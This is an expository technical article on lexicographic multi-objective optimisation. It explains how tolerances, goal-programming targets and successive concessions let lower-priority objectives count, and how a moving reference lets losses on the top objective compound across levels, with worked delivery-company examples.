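# How tolerances add up across priority levels in lexicographic optimisation

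## Ranked objectives and why they are given tolerances

Lexicographic optimisation is a method for choosing among options when the decision maker can rank several objectives by importance but will not trade one against another. An objective counts only between options that tie on every objective ranked above it. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words with the same first letter. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) describes the more important objective as "infinitely more important" than the less important one. Even a tiny loss on one objective therefore outweighs any gain on those ranked below it.

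People use such a ranking when one concern seems different in kind from the rest. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must obey orders unless that means harming someone, and must protect itself unless that means harming someone or disobeying. A safety rule ranked above a performance target has the same form.

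The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the decision maker multiplies each loss by a weight and minimises the total. To choose the weights, they must decide, for example, how many hours of delay are worth one injury. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives an example from machine learning. Most people who build classifiers agree that the error rate matters more than the size of the model, but they would struggle to defend weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Ranking avoids the need for weights, but people do not always have a full ranking to offer. The same paper has four objectives and finds a natural order for only two, so it runs its experiments with two orderings.

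### Strict order and the stage-by-stage method

The objectives $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are losses that the decision maker wants to keep small. An objective's rank is its priority level, and $f_1$ is at level 1, the top. Under strict lexicographic order, the better of two options is the one with the smaller loss at the first level from the top where they differ, and nothing below that level matters. AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization*, a manual page for a modelling system, gives the rule in this form.

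With more than a handful of options nobody compares them in pairs. The standard method solves a series of ordinary optimisation problems instead:

1. Minimise $f_1$ over all the options, and call the minimum $z_1$.
2. Minimise $f_2$ over the options with $f_1 = z_1$, and call the minimum $z_2$.
3. Minimise $f_3$ over the options with $f_1 = z_1$ and $f_2 = z_2$, and carry on in the same way down to $f_m$.

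*ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, gives the same sequence for objectives to maximise. *Application of tropical optimization for solving multicriteria problems of pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes each stage as a search through the solutions left by the previous stage, and the sequence ends early if only one solution remains. In the version in *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026), the process halts without an answer if any stage has no feasible solution or no finite minimum.

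If the method returns an option, that option is Pareto optimal, which means that no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Miettinen proves this by supposing that some other option is at least as good as the result on every objective. It cannot be better on $f_1$, because the result already has the minimum, so the two tie there. The other option is therefore still available at stage two, where the same reasoning applies to $f_2$, and so on down the list, so it is not better on any objective.

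For example, a delivery company has four plans to choose from and ranks injuries first, then lateness, then energy use, then cost. The scores are made up, and lower is better in every column.

| Plan | Injuries | Lateness | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 110 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| R | 120 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| S | 130 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Only P has the lowest injury score, 100, so the method stops after one stage and returns P, the strict solution. It does this even though no plan in the table does worse than P on any of the other three objectives. The size of P's margin on injuries doesn't matter either. If Q had scored 100.001 on injuries, with 30 points less lateness than P, the method would still return P.

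### Why exact ties are not enough

In this example three of the four objectives had no influence on the choice, and that outcome is typical. Miettinen illustrates the method with a drawing in which two points remain after the first stage and the second objective determines the choice between them. She concedes that the drawing is "somewhat too positive". If the most important objective has a unique optimum, the others have no influence. Even if it has several optima, probably only one of them will be optimal for the second objective, and the third will then have no influence.

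Continuous objectives make the problem worse, because a loss that varies smoothly usually has one lowest point. Suppose a company can put a depot anywhere along a road, at position $x$, and its losses are $f_1(x) = (x-3)^2$ and $f_2(x) = 10x$. Strict order puts the depot at $x = 3$, where $f_2$ is 30. The depot would stay at 3 if $f_2$ were any other function, so the second objective has no effect on the decision.

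Now let $f_1$ rise by 0.01 above its minimum. Every position from 2.9 to 3.1 becomes acceptable, and at 2.9 the second loss is 29, which is 1 less than at the minimum of $f_1$. Such a small rise in $f_1$ allows this much larger drop in the second loss because a smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum. In this example, an allowance of $\delta$ permits positions up to $\sqrt{\delta}$ on either side of the optimum, and $\sqrt{\delta}$ is much larger than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

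The same difficulty appears in planning problems, where the options are whole policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and the losses are long-run averages or expected totals. Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, study planning for a system that cannot observe its situation with certainty. They call exact ties "highly unlikely in practice" and expect that, without an allowance, the chosen policy would often optimise the top objective and ignore the others. Their test case is a car that can drive itself on major roads but not on back streets, with a driver who may be tired. The top objective is travel time, and one route is almost always slightly quicker than the others, so strict ordering selects it even if the tired driver has to steer the whole way. With an allowance on travel time, the car can take a slightly longer route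 along roads where it can drive itself.

A different complaint is that strict order misrepresents what people want. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, write that a lexicographic order "can be too rigid" because it rules out, for instance, accepting a minimal risk in return for a large reduction in cost. Miettinen also lists this as a drawback of the method, since a decision maker may find such a trade appealing. Some differences are also too small to be worth acting on. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* treats differences below a threshold (for example, 0.01 on normalised objectives) as ties.

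These motives call for allowances of different sizes. Someone who only wants to ignore meaningless differences needs an allowance about as large as the measurement error, and gives up nothing detectable. Someone who wants a good trade needs an allowance large enough to allow a gain in lower-priority objectives, and accepts a real loss in the top objective. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the size of the allowance indicates which purpose the decision maker had in mind.

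### The tolerant version

Wray and his co-authors call this allowance slack, solver manuals call it degradation, and many other writers call it a tolerance. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, credit Waltz with a 1967 variant of the stage-by-stage method in which each objective may exceed its optimum by a positive amount $\delta_j$ that the decision maker chooses. In another variant, which they take from Osyczka (1984), the allowance is a percentage of the optimum.

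With an absolute amount at each level, the definition runs as follows. Let $S_0$ be the set of all options. Then for each level $i = 1, \dots, m$ in turn,

$$z_i = \min_{x \in S_{i-1}} f_i(x), \qquad S_i = \{x \in S_{i-1} : f_i(x) \le z_i + \delta_i\}.$$

Here $\delta_i \ge 0$ is the tolerance at level $i$, $z_i$ is the reference value from which the decision maker measures it, and $S_i$ is the admissible set, the options still allowed after levels 1 to $i$ have been applied. The final choice comes from $S_m$. No later objective could benefit from a tolerance at the last level, so $\delta_m$ is normally zero. If every tolerance is zero, the definition reduces to strict lexicographic order. Skalse and colleagues define their nested sets of policies in the same way, except that they maximise rewards, so they keep policies whose reward is within the tolerance of the best remaining policy's.

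The minimum $z_2$ is the lowest value of $f_2$ within $S_1$, which may be well above the lowest value $f_2$ can reach without restrictions. A larger tolerance $\delta_1$ lets more options into $S_1$, so $z_2$ either falls or stays the same. The decision maker computes each $z_i$ once and keeps it through all later stages, which makes it a fixed reference. A moving reference is instead reset to whatever value the latest solution achieves.

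Commercial solvers have the tolerant version built in. *Multiple Objectives*, a page of the manual for the widely used solver Gurobi, describes one optimisation pass for each priority level. In its example for models with integer variables, the first objective has a base value of 100 and an absolute tolerance of 20, so the second pass searches among all solutions that score 120 or better on the first objective. *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) gives the same rule for another solver, but its printed formula mistakenly bounds the second objective instead of the first.

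Now suppose the delivery company grants a tolerance of 10 on injuries and none on anything else. (Plan S, without a subscript, has nothing to do with the sets $S_i$.)

- At level 1 the lowest injury score is 100, so $z_1 = 100$ and the limit is 110. Plans P and Q pass. R, at 120, and S, at 130, are out, and no later stage can bring them back. $S_1$ is {P, Q}.
- At level 2 the lowest lateness in $S_1$ is 20, which belongs to Q. P has 50, so $S_2$ is {Q}.
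- Levels 3 and 4 have only Q left to work on.

The company takes Q, and its injury score is 10 points higher than under strict order. With a tolerance of 9, the company would have kept the strict-order plan, because Q exceeds the limit of 109. Adding tolerances of 10 points on lateness and 10 on energy would not have changed the choice of Q. P misses the best lateness score by 30, so Q would still have been the only plan left after level 2. R's energy score is 40 points lower than Q's and its injury score is 10 points higher, but the company never considers that trade because the injury reference is fixed at 100.

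The company allowed a loss of 10 on injuries, its top objective, and the actual loss was 10. But it has three lower objectives, and it might accept some harm for the sake of each. If each one can add another loss of 10 on injuries, a long ranking could be much more dangerous than a short one with the same tolerances. Marler and Arora gave little guidance on what the relaxed methods produce, writing in 2004 that the nature of their solutions "is not straightforward and is not discussed in the literature". Skalse and colleagues later proved a limit on the eventual shortfall of one of their learning algorithms for a tolerance of any size, but the limit covers only the two highest-ranked rewards.

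Once P and Q had both passed level 1, their injury scores no longer counted, and the choice depended on lateness alone. Under the definition, a plan that scores 101 on injuries has no advantage over one that scores 110, and if the second plan is earlier by even a minute, the company takes it. The company may have thought of its 10 points as a margin it would seldom need, but the method will use all of them whenever that reduces lateness. How large can a tolerance be before the top objective, in practice, matters less to the choice than the one below it?

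## Targets and concessions in goal programming

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running factories, fleets and budgets, were working on this kind of problem by the 1960s. Their best-known tool for it is goal programming. The decision maker sets a target for each objective, a value that would be good enough, and looks for the plan that misses the targets by as little as possible. An objective stops influencing the choice once it reaches its target, so setting the target also determines how much room is left to improve lower-priority objectives.

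González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, trace goal programming to a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson, who wanted a formula for executive pay in a division of General Electric. The formula had to meet conditions that ordinary regression could not handle, so the three minimised the sum of the absolute errors, splitting each error into a positive and a negative part to keep the problem linear. Charnes and Cooper introduced the name in 1961, in a textbook appendix on linear problems that have no solution.

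Charnes and Cooper give the example of a machine-loading problem with two machine limits, $3x_1 + 2x_2 \le 12$ and $5x_1 \le 10$, and two demands, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 8$ and $x_2 - x_1 \ge 4$. No plan satisfies all four, because the first machine limit keeps $x_1 + x_2$ at 6 or less. They kept the machine limits as constraints and turned the demands into goals to approach as closely as possible. If only shortfalls count, the best plan is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 6$, which falls 2 short of the first demand and meets the second.

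That model adds the misses together, so a smaller miss on one goal can make up for a larger miss on another. Ijiri's 1965 book developed mathematics for ranking the goals instead, and books by Lee (1972) and Ignizio (1976) strongly influenced the field. Ignizio had already used goal programming in the early 1960s to place antennas for the Saturn/Apollo moon mission. By 1980 Kornbluth and Steuer were describing the goal programming of the previous decade as a search for a lexicographic minimum. *A note on the multidimensional dual* (Ignizio, 1984) called the ranked version one of the most common forms of goal programming.

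### Deviation variables and preemptive priorities

Each goal has a loss $f_i$, a target $t_i$ and two deviation variables, which record how far the plan lands from the target:

$$f_i(x) + n_i - p_i = t_i, \qquad n_i \ge 0,\; p_i \ge 0.$$

Here $n_i$ is the amount by which the plan falls below the target, and $p_i$ is the amount by which it goes above. The decision maker then decides which deviation is unwanted. For a loss, which should be low, it is $p_i$. For a quantity that should be high, such as output, it is $n_i$. If the plan should hit a goal exactly, both deviations are unwanted.

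In the ranked version the priorities are preemptive, meaning that no improvement at a lower level can justify a larger unwanted deviation at a higher one. The procedure is the strict stage-by-stage method applied to deviations instead of losses. It minimises $p_1$, then holds $p_1$ at that minimum while minimising $p_2$, and so on.

The strict method is still used, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes it for motion planning. Each stage adds constraints, so the whole sequence takes a lot of computation.

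Several goals can also share a level, in which case the method minimises a weighted sum of their unwanted deviations. The modeller then has to bring the deviations to a common scale because, as González-Pachón and Romero point out, quantities in different units cannot sensibly be added.

As an example, suppose a delivery company has 40 staff hours a week to divide between maintaining its vans ($m$ hours) and extra delivery work ($d$ hours). With no maintenance the vans break down 25 times a year, and each weekly hour of maintenance prevents half a breakdown. With no extra delivery work 120 parcels a week arrive late, and each hour removes 4 of them, until none are left at 30 hours. The losses are

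$$f_1 = 25 - 0.5m, \qquad f_2 = 120 - 4d, \qquad m + d \le 40.$$

Breakdowns come first, with a target of 10 a year. Late parcels come second, with a target of 60 a week.

At stage one, the company can reduce $p_1$ to zero with any plan that has at least 30 hours of maintenance. Stage two keeps $p_1$ at zero, which leaves at most 10 hours for deliveries. Using all 10 gives the best result, 80 late parcels, so $p_2 = 20$. The final plan is 30 hours of maintenance and 10 of deliveries, with 10 breakdowns a year. The company misses its second goal, but it has 40 fewer late parcels than if it had kept breakdowns at their minimum.

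### A generous target works as a tolerance

If the company put all 40 hours into maintenance, it would have 5 breakdowns a year, which is the lowest possible value, $z_1$. The target of 10 therefore allows 5 more breakdowns than this minimum, and the company would have reached the same plan by minimising breakdowns and then allowing a tolerance of 5.

This holds in general. If the target $t_1$ is at or above $z_1$, stage one ends with $p_1 = 0$, and stage two searches all the options with $f_1 \le t_1$. These are the options that a tolerance of $t_1 - z_1$ would admit. If the target is below $z_1$, no option reaches it. The smallest possible miss belongs to the options with $f_1 = z_1$, so stage two searches only those, as it would under strict order. The same reasoning applies at every level, with $z_i$ as the lowest value of $f_i$ among the options still available. Each target therefore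 contains a hidden tolerance of

$$\delta_i = \max(0,\; t_i - z_i).$$

With the target for late parcels fixed at 60, different targets for breakdowns give these plans:

| Target for breakdowns | Hidden tolerance | Maintenance hours | Delivery hours | Breakdowns | Late parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 120 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 60 |
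| 15 | 10 | 20 to 25 | 15 to 20 | 12.5 to 15 | 40 to 60 |

Between 5 and 12.5, the company uses the whole hidden tolerance, because every extra breakdown it accepts frees two hours and removes 8 late parcels. At 15 it can meet both goals with room to spare, and the method ranks all plans that do so equally.

Hexaly's *Multiobjective resolution*, a page from an older manual for an optimisation solver, recommends using targets for requirements that may be impossible to meet. A company that wants to serve its clients with at most 5 trucks, but isn't sure it can, makes its first objective the number of trucks above 5. If 5 trucks are enough, every plan with 5 or fewer scores zero on that objective, so a plan with 3 trucks has no advantage over a plan with 5, and the next objective decides between them.

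Supporters of goal programming see this indifference as a strength. González-Pachón and Romero base the method on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which holds that decision makers in complex organisations have limited information and conflicting interests, so they seek satisfactory results rather than trying to maximise anything. On this view, a company that sets a target of 10 breakdowns should be satisfied with 10. The argument is sound if 10 breakdowns are as good as 5 for the company. This is often doubtful for a safety objective, since people usually set the target at the worst level they can accept and would still prefer to do better.

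A target and a tolerance also have different effects when the minimum loss changes, because a target limits the loss itself, while a tolerance limits only how far the loss can be above the minimum. Suppose the company buys better vans that have 3 fewer breakdowns a year at any level of maintenance, so the minimum falls from 5 to 2. With the target still at 10, the company needs only 24 hours of maintenance and moves the other 6 to deliveries. It still has 10 breakdowns a year, and the whole benefit of the new vans goes to punctuality. With a tolerance of 5, the limit would fall to 7, maintenance would stay at 30 hours and the company would have 3 fewer breakdowns a year.

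### Goals that never affect the plan

A demanding target causes the opposite problem. If the company aims for 3 breakdowns, which it cannot achieve, only one plan comes closest, and that plan has no delivery hours. The plan stays the same whether the target for late parcels is 100 or zero. Goal programmers call such a goal redundant, and González-Pachón and Romero describe redundant goals as "mere ornaments" in the model.

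Redundancy is common. Amador Hidalgo and Romero (1989), in *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming*, examined 20 cases from the literature and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant. González-Pachón and Romero add that all but one of the applications in that study had at least one redundant level, and about half had two or more. The builders of these published models had presumably included the lower goals because they wanted them to affect the plan. The figures don't measure how much harm the redundancy did, because a plan may happen to meet a redundant goal even though the goal has no influence on it.

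González-Pachón and Romero give three reasons why lower-priority goals may have no effect on the choice of plan. There may be many priority levels, each of which can only narrow the choice for those below. The targets may be close to the best achievable values, which few plans can reach. There may also be many goals that the plan must meet exactly. A goal of "exactly 10 breakdowns" allows only a small part of the range of plans allowed by "at most 10". In a problem with two variables, two exact goals usually leave a single plan, so a third goal cannot affect the choice.

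A modeller can therefore reduce redundancy by using fewer levels, easier targets and one-sided goals. Easier targets amount to larger hidden tolerances, so the company accepts losses on higher goals to let lower ones influence the solution. Zykina (Зыкина, 2006) instead uses explicit concessions in *Последовательная Оптимизация Для Многокритериальной Задачи* so that every priority level affects the solution.

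### Concessions measured from the best value

Explicit concessions are about as old as ranked goal programming. In *An engineering approach*, a two-page article for control engineers, Waltz (1967) proposed them for problems where the engineer can rank the performance measures but has trouble combining them into one. The engineer applies the measures one after another, using the earlier results to choose the constraints for each stage. Waltz expected this to give a better compromise than "blind reliance on some preselected criterion".

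Waltz's constraint, $f_j(x) \le z_j + \delta_j$, is the absolute tolerance already defined, measured from the best value found at stage $j$. Marler and Arora note that larger concessions make the final solution less sensitive to the initial ranking. This helps an engineer who is unsure of the order but is a drawback for one who deliberately ranked safety first.

Osyczka's percentage version uses the constraint $f_j(x) \le (1 + \delta_j/100)\,z_j$, with $\delta_j$ between 0 and 100. It starts from the same $z_j$ but makes the concession proportional to $z_j$. The company's minimum is 5 breakdowns, so allowing 5 extra is a concession of 100%. With the better vans, the minimum is 2, so the same percentage would allow only 2 extra.

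*Optimization Toolbox*, an old MATLAB manual, criticises Waltz's approach because engineers find it hard to state priorities and acceptable bounds early in a project. The task is easier if they see the best value at each stage before deciding how much of it to give up.

The method of successive concessions, described in Russian-language work, is a procedure of this kind. Khachaturov (Хачатуров, 2020), in *Обобщенный метод множества эквивалентности для решения задач многокритериальной оптимизации*, presents it for criteria to be maximised. Its stages are the same as in Waltz's method, and each concession is likewise measured from the best value attainable within the earlier limits. The decision maker chooses an "economically justified" concession on each criterion only after finding that value.

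Korypaeva and Tabolin (Корыпаева and Таболин, 2025), in *Применение метода последовательных уступок при решении военно-прикладной задачи многокритериальной оптимизации*, apply the method of successive concessions to a planning exercise for a military fire unit. Each firefighting kit clears 2 hectares an hour, and each radiation clean-up kit clears 3. The top criterion is the area cleared per hour, and the second is the expected number of kits that fail. The plan they choose for area uses two firefighting kits and three clean-up kits, which clear 13 hectares an hour with 0.7 expected failures. A commander who finds 0.7 too high can concede some area. With a concession of up to 3 hectares an hour, the best plan uses one fewer firefighting kit, and expected failures fall to 0.5.

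The new plan clears 11 hectares an hour, so the commander gives up only 2 of the 3 hectares conceded. Kits come in whole numbers, and no plan that clears 10 hectares does better on failures. In their table of results, Korypaeva and Tabolin list this same plan as clearing 10, 11 or 12 hectares, depending on the concession, so they have entered the permitted limit instead of the area cleared. With a concession of 1 hectare, the plan isn't even admissible, and the commander would have to keep the original. A concession sets the maximum loss, and when there are few plans to choose from, the actual loss may be well below it.

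Concessions can also protect a solution from small errors in the data. If two plans tie on the top objective, an error of 0.001 can break the tie and change the result at every level below. A concession slightly larger than the error keeps both plans available. Nefedov (1983) studied this use of concessions in *On regularization of lexicographic problems by the method of minimum concessions*. Regularisation means replacing an unstable problem with a nearby stable one. Nefedov looked for the class of problems in which the smallest tolerable concessions are enough, and for some convex problems also estimated how far the stabilised solution can be from the true one.

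Khachaturov prefers a method without a ranking. He finds the best value of each criterion separately over all the options, allows a tolerance from that value, and keeps the options that satisfy every limit at once. The order of the criteria has no effect, and important criteria get small tolerances. The disadvantage is that sometimes no option satisfies every limit. In the van example, the best values are 5 breakdowns and no late parcels. Tolerances of 5 and 60 would allow at most 10 breakdowns and 60 late parcels, and no plan achieves both. To avoid this, Khachaturov first picks one acceptable option, then sets the tolerances wide enough to include it.

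| Method | Limit on the loss at level $j$ | Starting point for the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive goal programming | $t_j$, or $z_j$ if the target is out of reach | A target fixed in advance |
| Waltz | $z_j + \delta_j$ | Best value at that stage |
| Percentage version | $(1 + \delta_j/100)\,z_j$ | Best value at that stage |
| Successive concessions | $z_j + \delta_j$ | Best value at that stage |
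| Khachaturov's unranked method | Separate best value plus a tolerance | Best value over all options |

Khachaturov makes two objections to successive concessions. The first is that the best option for the top criterion may drop out at the second step. This is true, but someone who grants a concession has agreed to give up that option if a lower criterion benefits. The second is that the result may not be Pareto optimal, and he adds that the whole set of solutions may contain no Pareto optimal option. A single result can fail to be Pareto optimal, but only if several options tie at the last stage, because any option at least as good on every criterion would meet the same limits and still be available at the end. For the same reason, if the number of options is finite, the full set of options within the limits always contains a Pareto optimal one.

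### The dispute over preemptive priorities

Critics argue that preemptive priorities conflict with utility theory, which represents a person's preferences by giving each option a single score. No such score can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous quantities. González-Pachón and Romero attribute this to the order's lack of continuity. For example, a strict order ranks a plan with 5 breakdowns and 120 late parcels above one with slightly more than 5 breakdowns and no late parcels, however small the difference in breakdowns, but the ranking reverses when that difference is exactly zero.

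They reply that the modeller should ask whether the decision maker's preferences really are continuous, and use a weighted model if they clearly are. On this view, the fault lies with careless use of the ranking. This defends the method only for people whose preferences do have a jump. Setting a target doesn't remove the jump either. With a target of 10 breakdowns, the company is indifferent between 5 and 10, yet it will not accept 10.001 for any improvement in punctuality.

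*Optimization in multiple-objective linear programming problems with pre-emptive priorities* argues instead for keeping the ranking and dropping the targets. Priorities and targets are separate devices, and direct lexicographic optimisation has several advantages when the priorities really are preemptive. But dropping the targets also removes the hidden tolerances, so lower-priority objectives are likely to be redundant more often.

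Tamiz, Jones and Romero list redundancy checks as a standard modelling technique in their survey, *Goal programming for decision making*. González-Pachón and Romero warn against long lists of priorities and against relying on a single variant of the method. They recommend testing how different weights change the solution, and they see promise in interactive versions, where the decision maker revises the targets after seeing the results. They also describe interval goal programming, in which a decision maker who cannot name an exact target gives a range of satisfactory values, and only results outside that range are penalised.

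In the 1980s critics also objected that goal programming can return wasteful plans. For example, with targets of 15 breakdowns and 60 late parcels, the company can meet both goals with 20 hours of maintenance and 15 of deliveries, and leave 5 hours idle. González-Pachón and Romero think the critics were "making a mountain out of a molehill", since simple repairs exist. One repair, from Masud and Hwang, adds a final priority level that maximises the total amount by which the plan beats its targets.

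The repair removes the idle hours, but in this example it assigns all of them to deliveries, because each extra hour of deliveries beats the parcel target by 4 more parcels, while each extra hour of maintenance beats the breakdown target by only half a breakdown. The company ends up with 20 hours of each, 15 breakdowns and 40 late parcels, so it has used the whole hidden tolerance on its top objective even though it had already met its target for late parcels. If it wants the spare hours to go to its top objective, it can minimise breakdowns again once both targets are met. This gives 25 hours of maintenance and 15 of deliveries, with 12.5 breakdowns and 60 late parcels.

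## When tolerances add up and when they do not

A tolerance of 10 on injuries can mean 10 more than the lowest score the company could reach, or 10 more than the score of its current plan. With two priority levels these are the same, because the company enters the second level with the plan that has the lowest score. From the third level on they differ, and under the second reading the injury score can rise further with each added level.

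*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the usual meaning of a tolerance with a traveller who must arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". If the fastest trip takes 60 minutes, the limit is 72, whatever else the traveller cares about. Now suppose the traveller accepts a trip up to 20% longer than the latest plan, first for a cheaper route, then for a prettier one, then for one with fewer turns. The limit is 72 minutes at the first step, but it can rise to 86.4 at the second and almost 104 at the third.

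### Measuring from the best value

If the company measures from the lowest score, it has a fixed reference, and the limit on its total loss follows from the definition of the admissible sets. Every option in $S_1$ satisfies $f_1(x) \le z_1 + \delta_1$. Later stages only remove options, so

$$S_m \subseteq S_{m-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_1,$$

and the final choice, which comes from $S_m$, satisfies the same inequality. The top objective loses at most $\delta_1$, whether two levels follow it or two hundred. The tolerances further down do not appear in this limit at all, so a generous tolerance on lateness cannot push injuries past it (though it can have odd effects on the third level and below).

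Extra levels can still raise the actual loss up to the limit. Suppose the company grants a tolerance of 30 on injuries, so that all four of its plans pass the first stage. If lateness is the only other objective, Q, R and S tie with a lateness of 20, and the company may well take Q, which has an injury score of 110. If it adds energy to the ranking, Q drops out. If it also adds cost, only S is left, with an injury score of 130. The two additions have raised the injury score by 20 points, but no further addition can raise it above 130.

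Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, use a fixed reference in a planning problem where a system incurs several kinds of cost in reaching a goal. In their example, two paths lead to the goal. The upper path has a cost of 0 on the top objective and 1 on the second, while the lower path has a cost of 1 on the top objective and 0 on the second. With a tolerance of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which cuts the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7 and raises the expected top-level cost to 0.3, equal to the tolerance. The tolerance limits only the average over trips, so on three trips in ten the system incurs a top-level cost of 1, more than three times the tolerance. A policy that must take the same path every time has to take the upper one. For a safety objective, someone has to decide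 whether limiting the average is appropriate.

A fixed reference also protects much less if the tolerance applies to each decision instead of the whole plan. In one family of learning algorithms from Skalse and colleagues, the agent may at every step choose an action whose expected long-run reward is up to $\tau$ below the best. These losses add up over time, even with only two objectives. They prove that the top reward falls by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 100 times the tolerance.

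Their proof includes a case that reaches this limit. The agent is always in the same situation and has two actions, one worth $\tau$ and the other worth nothing. The worthless action is always within the tolerance, and an agent that always takes it loses

$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

### Measuring from the latest plan

With a moving reference, the company starts each stage from the plan $x_{i-1}$ that it chose at the previous stage. It then picks the plan $x_i$ that minimises $f_i$, on the condition that no higher objective gets worse by more than its tolerance:

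$$f_j(x_i) \le f_j(x_{i-1}) + \delta_j \quad \text{for every } j < i.$$

Write $\delta$ for the tolerance on the top objective. The plan $x_1$ has the lowest possible loss, $z_1$. After stage two the loss is at most $z_1 + \delta$. Stage three may add another $\delta$ to whatever stage two left, so the loss is then at most $z_1 + 2\delta$. After $k$ levels,

$$f_1(x_k) \le z_1 + (k-1)\delta.$$

If the tolerance is a fraction $\rho$ of the latest value, and $z_1$ is positive, each stage multiplies the limit instead of adding to it:

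$$f_1(x_k) \le (1+\rho)^{k-1} z_1.$$

The delivery company can run its four plans through this procedure with the same tolerances as before, 10 on injuries and zero on everything else.

| Stage | Limits | Plans allowed | Choice | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injuries | None | P, Q, R, S | P | 100 |
| 2. Lateness | Injuries 110 | P, Q | Q | 110 |
| 3. Energy | Injuries 120, lateness 20 | Q, R | R | 120 |
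| 4. Cost | Injuries 130, lateness 20, energy 10 | R, S | S | 130 |

The company ends up with S and an injury score of 130, whereas with the fixed reference it chose Q, which scored 110. S was far outside the limit at stage two, but by stage four the limit had risen enough to allow it. When the reference moves, the sets of allowed plans are no longer nested, so a plan that the company has ruled out can become allowed again.

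S may be a good plan. Compared with Q, it saves 40 points of energy and 50 of cost for 20 more points on injuries, and some companies would accept that. But this company agreed only to a tolerance of 10, and at every stage, a check of the new plan against the previous one would have found the increase in injuries within that tolerance.

The gap widens as the ranking gets longer. The next table shows the highest loss each method permits, starting from a top-level loss of 100.

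| Priority levels | Fixed reference, tolerance 10 | Moving reference, tolerance 10 | Moving reference, tolerance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 121 |
| 4 | 110 | 130 | 133 |
| 6 | 110 | 150 | 161 |
| 11 | 110 | 200 | 259 |

A 10% tolerance in a six-level ranking may therefore compound to a 61% loss, because five stages follow the first and $1.1^5$ is about 1.61.

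These are worst cases. A stage adds its full tolerance to the top-level loss only if its objective improves as the top-level result gets worse, and if some option uses the whole allowance. If R had been no more dangerous than Q, the company would have moved from Q to R without any increase in injuries. A later stage can even reduce the top-level loss if the plan that suits its objective is also safer.

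A moving reference never protects the top objective better than a fixed one with the same tolerance. Since $z_1$ is the minimum loss, the latest plan's loss is at least $z_1$, so the moving limit is at least as high as the fixed limit. The only benefit of moving the reference is more room for the lower objectives, and a larger fixed tolerance provides that room explicitly.

### Two references in one learning method

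It isn't always obvious which reference a method uses. Skalse and colleagues have a second family of algorithms, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy in small steps, and their description of it contains both kinds. They maximise rewards, so here the top level suffers when its score falls. For the reward at level $i$ they state the problem as

$$\text{maximise } K_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \ \text{ for every } j < i,$$

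where $K_j(\theta)$ measures how well the policy does on reward $j$. The reference $k_j$ is the score of the policy that came out of the previous stages.

Taken literally, this is a moving reference. When the third reward is optimised, the previous policy may already be $\tau$ below the best value of the top reward because of the second. Optimising the third can lower the top reward by another $\tau$, so with $m$ rewards the top one can finish $(m-1)\tau$ below its best.

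The algorithm they print works differently. It keeps resetting each reward's reference to the current score until that score converges. Lower rewards have slower learning rates, so the top reward's score converges before the others have much influence on the policy. Its reference is then fixed at about the best score the policy can reach, and from that point the top reward can lose at most one tolerance. Skalse and colleagues say that the method should converge "as if done step-by-step under fixed constraints".

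A programmer could still get this wrong. The convergence check runs at every step of the training loop, and the printed line does not specify that a reward that has converged once counts as converged from then on. If the check starts afresh each time, the top score moves again when the second reward begins to affect the policy, and the algorithm resets the reference to the new, lower score. To keep the reference fixed, the program has to store the converged value and never overwrite it.

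Unusually, Skalse and colleagues include the tolerance because their technique for handling the constraints only works if some policy satisfies all of them with room to spare, not to allow gains in the lower-priority rewards. They shrink it towards zero during training. With one allowance per level, the total of $(m-1)\tau$ also shrinks to zero, so both versions approach the strict solution, apart from approximation errors.

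Shrinking the tolerance is not enough to limit the total loss if the algorithm resets the reference at every training step. Their conditions allow a tolerance of $1/t$ at step $t$, for example, and the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. The total also grows without limit if $\tau$ stays constant, as in the written problem. With six rewards and a constant tolerance of 0.1, the top reward can lose 0.1 under a fixed reference and 0.5 under a moving one.

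Their experiments could not have revealed the difference. All three safety tasks have one cost and one reward, and with two levels the two references coincide. In one of these tasks, balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, they varied the tolerance of an algorithm from the other family between 0 and 1, and performance changed fairly gradually. That is reassuring about the size of a single tolerance but does not show how several combine. They did test longer lists of rewards, but there they measured how long the algorithms took to learn.

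### Chains of swaps

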